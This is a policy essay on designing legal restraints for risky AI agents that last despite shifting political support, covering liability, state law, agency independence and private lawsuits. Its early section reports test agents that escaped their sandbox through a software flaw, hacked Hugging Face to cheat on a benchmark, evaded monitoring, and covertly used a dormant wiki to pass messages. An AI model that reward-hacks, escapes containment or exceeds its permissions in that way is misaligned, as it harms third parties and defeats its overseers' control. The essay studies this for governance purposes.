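# Designing Restraints on Risky AI That Survive Swings in Political Will

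## Why restraints on AI agents depend on politics

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps towards a goal. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent makes a plan, runs code, opens web pages, logs in to services and tries another route when something fails, without a person approving each move. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes agents as systems that make decisions "within parameters but without supervision". Customers pay for that independence, but it also means that a mistake, or an unwelcome way of reaching the goal, can go a long way before anyone sees it. Developers cannot reliably show in advance that a capable agent will keep to its limits, so many of the agents they want to sell are doubtful agents, meaning systems that may be harmless but whose safety nobody has shown.

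Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to release such agents anyway. Suppose an early release would bring a company a gain B, the agent has a probability p of causing harm H, and the company would pay for only a share s of that harm. The company can expect to gain from the release whenever B is larger than s × p × H. Leaving aside the benefits to users, society as a whole can expect to lose whenever p × H is larger than B. With invented figures, a release worth $100 million that carries a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage has an expected cost of $500 million. A company that expects to pay a tenth of the damage faces an expected cost of only $50 million, so it goes ahead.

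Rivals make B larger, because a company that waits may lose its market position as well as some months of sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a Google DeepMind employee's view that a company without a lead cannot risk a pause: "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Promises have not held up well under this pressure. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines. Companies do sometimes hold back. In August 2026, while preparing to go public, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed a model named Astra. But it did so after a public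 embarrassment, and nothing obliged its competitors to do the same.

A restraint, or brake, is anything that makes releasing a doubtful agent slower, more expensive or illegal. In the terms above, it raises the share s that the company pays, reduces or delays the gain B, or rules out release.

Some restraints act before release, such as compulsory safety tests, licences, audits, and customers' refusal to buy without evidence. They can prevent harm, but only if someone has the staff and legal power to refuse at the time and enforce the refusal. Other restraints act after harm, such as damages, fines and court orders to stop. These need a victim, proof, and a defendant who can pay, and they influence a release only to the extent that the company expects them to be enforced later. Insurance does some of both, since the insurer sets its price before the harm and pays afterwards.

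Many of these restraints depend on political will, meaning the readiness of those in office to pass, fund and enforce rules on AI. Political will can fail at any of these stages. For example, legislators may have to narrow a rule until it covers little in order to pass it, or a government may assign too few people to enforce a good rule.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that staff had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block such work, in order to see the models' full ability. The environment had no direct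 internet access, but it could reach one internal service, the package software Artifactory, which fetched code libraries from public repositories.

The agents found a flaw in Artifactory that its maker did not know about and used it to get out of the test environment. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. OpenAI says the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym and looked for a way to get them. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). According to OpenAI's later technical report, summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full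 control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. As far as OpenAI could establish, the agents did all of this to cheat on a test.

Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The other, which did most of it, was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

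Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true if staff saw odd behaviour in OpenAI's network but did not connect it to an attack on another company, and the technical report suggests this is what happened. According to Sabin's summary, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alarm and decided the evaluation could continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's notice, agents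 were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems, where they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

The episode was not an isolated one. OpenAI found that in some training runs models had received rewards after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, which can reinforce that behavior. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. How often this had happened before is unknown, because most of what the public knows comes from the companies themselves. Even the outside investigators, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

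### Who could have acted

No American authority had to approve the test beforehand. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and in the first days the federal government only monitored the situation, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Two older federal powers might apply: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, and the Federal Trade Commission's authority to police unfair and deceptive business practices. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found no clear-cut answer under existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is difficult to apply because its main offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. An expert at the Future of Life Institute told KQED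 that if a foreign state had done the same thing, the United States would probably have called it espionage and brought charges or imposed sanctions.

The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leadership's decisions "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Other members of Congress had demanded key records with little result.

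California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, did not apply to the hack. It requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, but it covers a narrow set of incidents and excludes what happens during safety evaluations. An official of that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

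State attorneys general moved faster, using general statutes not written for AI, so they needed no new legislation to begin. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and halt such tests until it could show that it could control them (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI could decline that demand, but Alabama went further. On 24 August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws (Priest, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation. Consumer-protection law fits the case only loosely, since it mainly concerns how a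 business deals with its customers and the direct victim here was another company.

The European Union was closer to having a regulator with real powers, but the timing was unlucky. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained the authority to demand evaluations and access to frontier models on 2 August, with 36 people in the unit that would use it. The duty to report serious incidents begins only once a company places a model on the market, so it did not cover the prototype chiefly responsible for the breach, which was never on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap while describing a separate escape, in which OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language website for two months and used it to pass messages. OpenAI did file a report on that escape,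 but outside researchers had found it after both OpenAI's monitoring and the regulator's had missed it.

A rule that takes effect at release therefore does not cover an agent that causes harm in the laboratory. This gap matters for design because commercial pressure to release an agent also pushes developers to test it quickly, and in this case the testing caused the harm.

### Swings in support, 2023 to 2027

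American support for restraining AI has changed direction several times in little more than three years.

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the federal government.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill for compulsory safety measures at frontier developers. Eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened against it and called the dangers it addressed hypothetical.
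- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.
- July 2026: after two and a half years in which most of the large companies had resisted binding rules, 1,134 AI insiders asked Washington for a way to slow the race.
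- 21 August 2026: OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a pause mechanism.
- 3 September 2026: Wiener, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and other lawmakers called for slower development at frontier companies. Senator Bernie Sanders was among those who wanted a full pause.
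- November 2026: the midterm elections produced the Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January 2027.

The support for regulation in the last few entries followed a scare, and a quiet year or an economic downturn could undo it before it leads to a federal statute. Lehane expected a national law in the first part of 2027. That may happen, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Party is also a poor guide to how a politician will vote. Hawley and the attorneys general of Iowa and Alabama are Republicans. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the Democrats who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the breach that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. The companies have shifted as well. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the firms now asking for rules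 had been pushing less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws, as The Next Web reported.

Political support for restraints rises and falls within a few years, but a restraint has to work throughout. A company can release an agent during even a short period when the restraint is not in force, and it may be impossible to recall the agent afterwards, especially if outsiders have copied the model. A company that expects a rule to lapse can also wait it out or delay spending on compliance.

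### Seven candidates

Seven kinds of restraint might survive swings in political will, because each gets at least part of its force from people other than the federal officials in office at the time.

- Liability lets those whom an agent has harmed claim money in court from its developer, or from its deployer, the business or public body that put it to use.
- Insurance turns the risk into a price, since an insurer that would have to pay for the harm can raise the premium, set conditions or refuse cover.
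- Technical standards put in writing what careful development and testing involve, so that auditors, customers and judges have something to measure a company against.
- State law works through legislatures and attorneys general who answer to their own voters and keep their own electoral calendar.
- Foreign law reaches American developers through their wish to sell in other markets, the European Union above all, though the EU has itself postponed parts of its AI Act.
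- Procurement is the power of large buyers, public and private, to make evidence of safety a condition of the contract.
- Public expertise is the staff, money, information and legal powers that let a public body judge an agent for itself, without relying on what the developer chooses to disclose.

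## How to test whether a restraint will last

Nobody can forecast political will ten years ahead. It is easier to work out whose continued cooperation a restraint needs, since that depends mostly on its legal form and who funds it. Four questions cover most of what someone needs to ask about a draft or a law already in force.

1. Who must act for it to work? If a company needs a licence to release an agent, an idle licensing office holds the release up. If the only threat is a fine, an idle office lets the release through.
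2. Who can switch it off, and by what vote or signature? The list should include courts and higher levels of government as well as the body that made the rule.
3. Who gains from keeping it? People who would lose money or protection have a reason to lobby and sue when someone attacks it.
4. How would its failure show? A repeal makes the news, while an enforcement office can stop opening cases without anyone outside noticing.

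President Biden's 2023 order on AI does badly on this test. Developers had to submit safety-test results and federal staff had to use them. A later president could cancel the order alone, and few people outside government would have missed it. California's SB 53 is harder to cancel, because that takes a new act of the state legislature, an act of Congress or a court ruling. But its failures may go unnoticed because companies report on themselves. The state's hearing on the Hugging Face breach left it unclear whether any company was complying.

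### How restraints end

Restraints end in at least six ways, and only some of them require anyone to vote.

- Repeal: the body that made the rule cancels it. In 1988 Congress expanded medical cover for the elderly and raised their premiums to pay for it. Wealthier pensioners objected to buying cover they already had, and Congress repealed the law almost at once, as Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, recounts.
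- Preemption: federal law displaces state law. The Trump administration has also looked for ways to get a similar result without a new statute. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, one of them is to make federal infrastructure money depend on a state's AI rules.
- Delay: legislators push back the starting date. The European Union has done this with parts of its AI Act, and Colorado's legislature postponed its own AI act and then rewrote it.
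- Defunding: the legal powers stay on the books but the money stops. In 1995 Congress did this to the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of scientific advice since 1972.
- Non-enforcement: officials have the powers and leave them unused. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, describes how Democrats in Congress accused Republican administrations from Nixon's onward of feeble enforcement, and at times none, in civil rights, environmental and consumer law.
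- Capture: officials who deal with the same companies every day, and rarely with anyone else, come to treat those companies as the people they serve.

Amendments too small to attract opposition can also gradually weaken a restraint. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 abolished many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Congress never repealed the act, but by 2005 it had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed parts of the reform.

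A government that does not want to argue publicly against safety can most conveniently end a restraint through non-enforcement or capture, because neither needs a vote and both leave little for a court to review. Anyone relying on a restraint should therefore track a figure that would reveal them, such as the enforcement office's staff numbers or the number of cases it opens each year.

### What it takes to undo each legal form

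| Legal form | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company | An internal decision, which it may not announce |
| Executive order | The president, or a court | One signature, or a ruling that the order is unlawful |
| Agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Usually public notice, comments and reasons that can survive a lawsuit. For a recent rule, Congress can act by simple majorities if the president signs |
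| Federal statute | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | Passage through both houses, normally with 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and a signature or two-thirds of both houses over a veto |
| Court-made law | A court with authority to overrule it, or in most fields a legislature | A suitable case and a new ruling, or a statute |

Statutes last longer than orders largely because a bill to repeal a statute must clear the same obstacles as the bill that created it. These are committees, both houses, the Senate filibuster and possibly a veto, which *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang, 2021) calls Congress's "many veto gates". No comprehensive federal AI statute exists, so at present these gates work against restraint on AI by making such a statute hard to pass.

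Court-made law includes most of the rules on negligence, which make people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges developed these rules case by case, mostly in state courts, so a president can't revoke them with a signature and they don't depend on annual funding. But a legislature can override them, and a high court can abandon its own precedent even after people have relied on it for generations, as the US Supreme Court did in June 2026.

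### Agency independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of a century, American legislators who feared a hostile president routinely gave regulatory power to a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The Supreme Court upheld their protection from dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

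In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed that result, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president. In his view, officials who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, and they can do so only if the president may remove them at will. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, all of which the Court counts as executive power. The Court therefore held that FTC commissioners cannot be protected from dismissal, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's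 Executor*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, answered that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal and that the ruling upset a practice going back to 1887.

The decision covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Trump had already fired Democratic members of other agencies, including ones that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court left in force an order that keeps Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia.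 The Court based the exception on the Fed's historical roots in the early national banks, and an AI regulator could not claim a similar history.

Under the ruling, FTC commissioners keep their jobs only as long as the president wants, and the FTC is one of the few federal bodies with a plausible claim to act on an incident like the Hugging Face breach. A new federal AI commission with power to license or punish could not rely on fixed terms to protect its members from removal either. A body that only tested models and published the results might be better protected, because the Court did not decide the status of offices without executive power, but such a body could not stop a release. The ruling does not apply to state agencies, which are governed by state constitutions.

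Congress keeps some tools that can stop an agency from acting. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, supermajority votes within a commission, and the Senate's refusal to confirm nominees. These help against a president who wants an agency to do too much, but a president who wants it to do nothing can use a quorum rule to block it by leaving seats empty. Taking powers back from the agencies would be harder still. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill, so Congress would need enough votes to override the veto.

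### Rules that degrade gracefully

If an agency's independence cannot keep a restraint working, the restraint must be able to work without the agency. Asterisk's essay borrows the engineering term "graceful degradation", which describes systems that keep working in a reduced way after a part fails, like an aircraft that can land after losing an engine. It notes that AI policy under both Biden and Trump has relied heavily on the executive branch for expertise and oversight. In ten years, the people running that branch may want the opposite of what a law's drafters wanted. Drafters should therefore assume that their allies will lose office, and should put powers in statute and divide them among several bodies.

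One of the essay's examples is a bill on AI whistleblowers that would let an employee go to federal court, without any official's consent, if the Department of Labor had not decided the complaint within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a badly reasoned rejection before the deadline, but it would then be responsible for a decision that others could attack.

According to the essay, dividing authority also slows a government that wants to do something sensible quickly, and some state experiments will be bad ones. Congress has been dividing authority for decades. Farhang and the political scientist Miranda Yaver examined significant regulatory statutes from 1947 to 2008, counting the bodies each law empowered and the overlaps between them. They found that Congress spread power more widely when one party held the presidency and the other held Congress. Farhang thinks the net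 effect on policy is very hard, perhaps impossible, to assess. There is thus a fairly good case that dividing authority helps a restraint survive, but it is much less certain that it produces better policy.

### Private lawsuits as a substitute for officials

The best-tested fallback is the private right of action, which lets private parties as well as officials sue over a breach. Farhang counted more than 1.6 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws in the decade before 2011, and private parties filed about 97% of them.

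Whether people use such a right to sue depends on money. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a plaintiff with a modest claim can win and still end up poorer. Congress can change this by making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees, or by doubling or tripling the damages. Lawyers who work for profit will then take the cases without needing the president's approval.

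This arrangement arose almost by accident. When Congress debated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, liberals wanted a strong federal agency to act against job discrimination. Conservative Republicans, whose votes the bill needed, feared what a Democratic administration would do with such an agency, so they replaced its enforcement powers with private lawsuits. Civil rights groups thought the change had gutted the law, but they got a rule on legal fees added. In the first half of the 1970s, job discrimination suits rose from about 400 a year to about 4,000. By then Nixon was president, and the same groups, which now saw the federal bureaucracy as an opponent, pressed Congress to put fee rules into other civil rights laws. Environmental and consumer groups did the same for their own statutes. Private suits to enforce federal statutes rose from 3 per 100,000 people in 1967 to 29 in 1996. The Reagan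 administration tried to reduce the incentives to sue and, in Farhang's account, failed completely.

The pattern holds over a much longer period. Farhang (2008), in *Public Regulation and Private Lawsuits in the American Separation of Powers System*, used a statistical model to study when Congress created incentives for private suits between 1887 and 2004. Conflict between Congress and the president was a powerful cause. Congress was also more likely to create these incentives when the majority party faced a higher risk of losing seats, as one would expect if legislators use lawsuits to protect their work from successors. Democratic control of Congress was another predictor, but that may be changing. Burbank and Farhang (2021), in *A New (Republican) Litigation State?*, studied bills from 1989 to 2018 and concluded that support for such suits no longer divides the parties in Congress as it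 once did.

Private suits can restrain AI agents only to a degree, because they need an injured party and a near miss may leave nobody with a claim. The Supreme Court made them harder to bring in *TransUnion* (2021), when it held that people cannot sue for damages in federal court over a breach of the law that did them no concrete harm. *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II* describes several attacks on private enforcement, including a constitutional argument that it takes power that belongs to the president. *Slaughter* may help that argument, since the majority treated suing companies on the government's behalf as a core executive task. The same article counts more than 350 federal private rights of action and more than ten thousand state ones, and the state ones are much less exposed to arguments about presidential power.

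### Who defends a law after it passes

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the survival of all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes were more likely to lose money, change or end when control of Congress passed to the other party. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that during its first ten years a programme has a 4% or 5% chance each year of being altered or ended, including a 1% chance of ending outright. If those odds are independent from year to year, between a third and two-fifths of programmes change or end in their first decade. Programmes that last ten years are much more likely to continue unaltered.

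AI restraints may do worse than these averages. Federal programmes usually pay people, who then defend the programmes. A restraint on AI companies mostly protects people who will never know it protected them, so they are less likely to defend it.

Patashnik's own research is closer to this case. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes the reforms Patashnik studied as the hardest kind to achieve, because they serve the general public without a powerful interest group behind them. *Reforms at Risk* followed such reforms in six policy areas after the publicity had ended. Patashnik found that the lasting ones changed who had power and money in the field. Airline deregulation is the clearest example. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, some of the old carriers went bankrupt, and others invested on the assumption that the market would stay open. Little remained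 of the coalition that might have restored the old system. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, left members of Congress with the same reasons to hand out tax breaks, and they handed out more.

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) turned this research into a checklist of warning signs that analysts can look for before a law passes. In the interview, Patashnik said one sign is that a law spreads its benefits thinly over many people while imposing large early losses on a small group. Almost any restraint on frontier developers would do this. A law is also more vulnerable when its costs arrive before its benefits. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance, imposed visible costs early, but some of its main benefits arrived three or four years later, and its opponents took advantage of the delay. Patashnik also cites a study by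 Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported than a law that received the same number of votes from a mix of both parties.

Designers can make a restraint more likely to last. It will have defenders if it gives work to auditors, insurers or plaintiffs' lawyers, or if repealing it would put companies that have already paid to comply at a disadvantage to rivals that have not. It should also produce something useful early, such as published test results. And since opinion on AI does not yet follow party lines closely, it is worth compromising a good deal on the text to win sponsors from both parties.

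### When one statute disables several restraints

An obvious response to this fragility is to adopt many restraints and hope that some survive. This helps more if they fail independently. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose five restraints each have a 60% chance of holding, and the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. The chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that Congress passes a statute that disables three of them. If it does not pass, all five fail with the same probability as before. If it does, three are gone and the other two both fail with probability 0.4², or 16%. Altogether:

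0.7 × 0.4⁵ + 0.3 × 0.4² ≈ 0.007 + 0.048 = 0.055

The risk of losing every restraint is now about 5.5%, more than five times as high as before, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the statute. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. Adding a sixth restraint with the same 60% chance of surviving would reduce the risk to about 2.2% if the statute could not disable it, but only to about 5.1% if it could.

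Depending on its wording, a federal law that preempted state AI rules might remove state safety statutes, lawsuits under state law and the conditions states set when they buy software all at once, while leaving European law and private contracts alone. Court rulings can have the same kind of effect, and *Slaughter* probably weakened dozens of agencies in a day. A recession or a long quiet period could also lower every restraint's odds of lasting at the same time, in which case even the 5.5% is too optimistic.

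### Durability against strength

The calculation counts one surviving restraint as a success, even if that restraint does little. Some rules survive because they require little. The Affordable Care Act kept its popular ban on charging sick people more for insurance, but it lost the requirement to buy insurance, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. Economists had considered some of these cost controls among the most important parts of the law. Scheffler (2024) found that some of the law's consequential provisions disappeared before they took effect, and attributed this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a bill pass make the law easier to dismantle. California's experience with AI is similar so far, since the governor vetoed the demanding bill and signed the narrow one. A rule that is certain to survive but prevents one harmful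 release in fifty does less good than a rule that has even odds of surviving and would prevent half of them.

Legislators who make strong rules last may entrench a mistake. Nobody knows which tests will matter for the AI agents of 2030, and a statute that names the wrong ones could keep companies busy with them for years. Bullock (2026), describing a proposal he developed with Christoph Winter, argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now and build up the information and staff to regulate later if they need to. He accepts that people confident that tight regulation is worth its downsides will find this inadequate. The proposal also assumes that a future government will want to use what an earlier one built, and that governments will have time to act once the danger is clear.

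A partial solution is to put duties and powers, such as disclosure, access for inspectors and the right to sue, in statute and leave technical thresholds to a rule that officials can revise. But if officials can easily tighten a threshold, they can also easily loosen it. Legislators could let the agency tighten thresholds by itself but require a vote to loosen them, though an overly strict threshold would then be harder to correct than an overly loose one.

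## Liability: making developers pay for the harm they cause

Tort law lets people who suffer harm claim money from whoever caused it. Most of it is judge-made state law, and it already applies to AI companies, so an injured person can sue without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI statute or for a regulator to act. The defendant has to answer the claim, and the judge has to decide it. Before trial, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which may reveal things the company never reported. Lawyers in injury cases often work for a share of the award, so the victim does not need to be rich.

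How much liability restrains a developer depends on whether existing rules fit AI agents and whether the company could pay for the worst harm its agent might do.

### How a claim would run

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove four things, normally by showing that each is more likely than not. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 breach.

- Duty: OpenAI owed Hugging Face reasonable care. People generally owe this to anyone they might foreseeably injure or whose property they might damage. American courts are much more reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, and a hacking agent may cause little else.
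- Breach: OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would have. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists what courts weigh here: the foreseeable risks, how bad the harm could be, and the burden of adequate safeguards. Hugging Face could point to the alarm on 27 June, after which staff let the evaluation continue.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result. OpenAI might say that nobody could have expected agents to attack another company for the answers to a test. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, takes the opposite view in a separate case and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".
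- Damage: Hugging Face suffered a loss that a court can value. An escape that hurts nobody gives a court nothing to award.

An agent's independence causes the most trouble when courts decide causation. If a person deliberately does something harmful after the defendant's mistake, a court may find that the later act, not the mistake, caused the harm. An agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so if courts treated its choices the same way, nobody would pay. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, telling a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

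The plaintiff still has to work out whom to sue. One company may train the model, a second build an agent around it, and a third deploy the agent with far more access than it needs. Each can blame the others, and the logs that would show who was at fault belong to the defendants.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence covers too little. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual tests and installed the usual safeguards, not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that followed standard practice would then escape liability even if its engineers knew that practice was inadequate.

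Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. If an item differs from its design, the maker is liable however careful it was. But an agent that misbehaves usually doesn't differ from what its developer trained, so the plaintiff must argue that the design itself is defective. Many states then require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable safer design existed. A plaintiff might not be able to describe a safer model, but could describe a safer product, such as an agent that needs a person's approval before it uses a password. American courts have also disagreed for decades about whether software is a product. And product liability fits badly when the agent was a research prototype that the company never sold, as in the Hugging Face breach.

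Strict liability makes a defendant pay whether or not it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Broadly, the activity must be uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when people are careful. Weil argues that developing frontier AI qualifies because developers do not understand the systems they create. Training the most capable models is uncommon, since only a few companies do it, though a company would point out that a very large number of people use AI every day without injury. The requirement of physical harm is a more serious obstacle, since an agent that steals data or empties bank accounts might not meet it. A court could extend the doctrine to AI without legislation, though a trial judge would probably leave such a large step to a higher court.

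Legislators can also define liability by what the AI did. According to AI Frontiers, a bill before Rhode Island's senate in 2025 would have made developers liable when their AI injured someone other than its user, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. Developers would have been liable even if they had taken care. If a claim depended on knowledge or intent, the court would have presumed that the AI had it unless the defendant showed otherwise. This approach would avoid most of the argument over industry practice, but it needs a new statute, which a later legislature could repeal.

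### What American courts decided in 2025 and 2026

The decision most helpful to plaintiffs came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI's platform, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. The ruling did not establish that anyone was liable. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on private terms, so no appeals court reviewed it.

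OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, arguing among other things that a careful company would not have released a system known to invent facts about people. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, and found that Walters had not shown any lack of care. The case closely fits Weil's account of negligence, since the judge would not treat the release itself as careless.

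In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on him and one-third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Juries are evidently willing to make a developer pay when a human was also at fault. This matters for AI agents because a customer will often have given the agent a careless instruction or too much access.

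None of the three cases involved an agent that attacked a stranger on its own initiative. Still, they suggest that a claim over such an attack could reach a jury if someone was killed or injured and the plaintiff can name a specific design choice. A claim for financial loss against a developer that followed normal practice looks much weaker.

### What a company expects to pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it expects to pay. A company has a financial reason to spend another million dollars on testing only if doing so would reduce its expected payments by more than a million. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it might cause would therefore spend as much on safety as society would want. In practice, companies expect to pay less, because some victims never sue, others cannot prove their case, and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

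The last of these matters most for catastrophes. In a hypothetical example, a company worth $200 billion is about to release an agent that might cause an accident the courts could deal with or, much less probably, a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | What the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensable accident | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
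| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $20 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 99% of the expected harm, but the company can lose only its $200 billion, so a 0.01% chance of catastrophe adds just $20 million to its expected loss. Suppose that $300 million of extra testing would halve both probabilities. The testing would be worth doing because it would spare society $505 million in expected harm, but the company would have no financial reason to do it because it would save only $15 million.

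A defendant is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Even the richest company is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe, and small companies are judgment-proof against much smaller ones. A start-up worth $2 billion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it has an expected liability of just $200,000. A large developer can get a similar advantage by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, since courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

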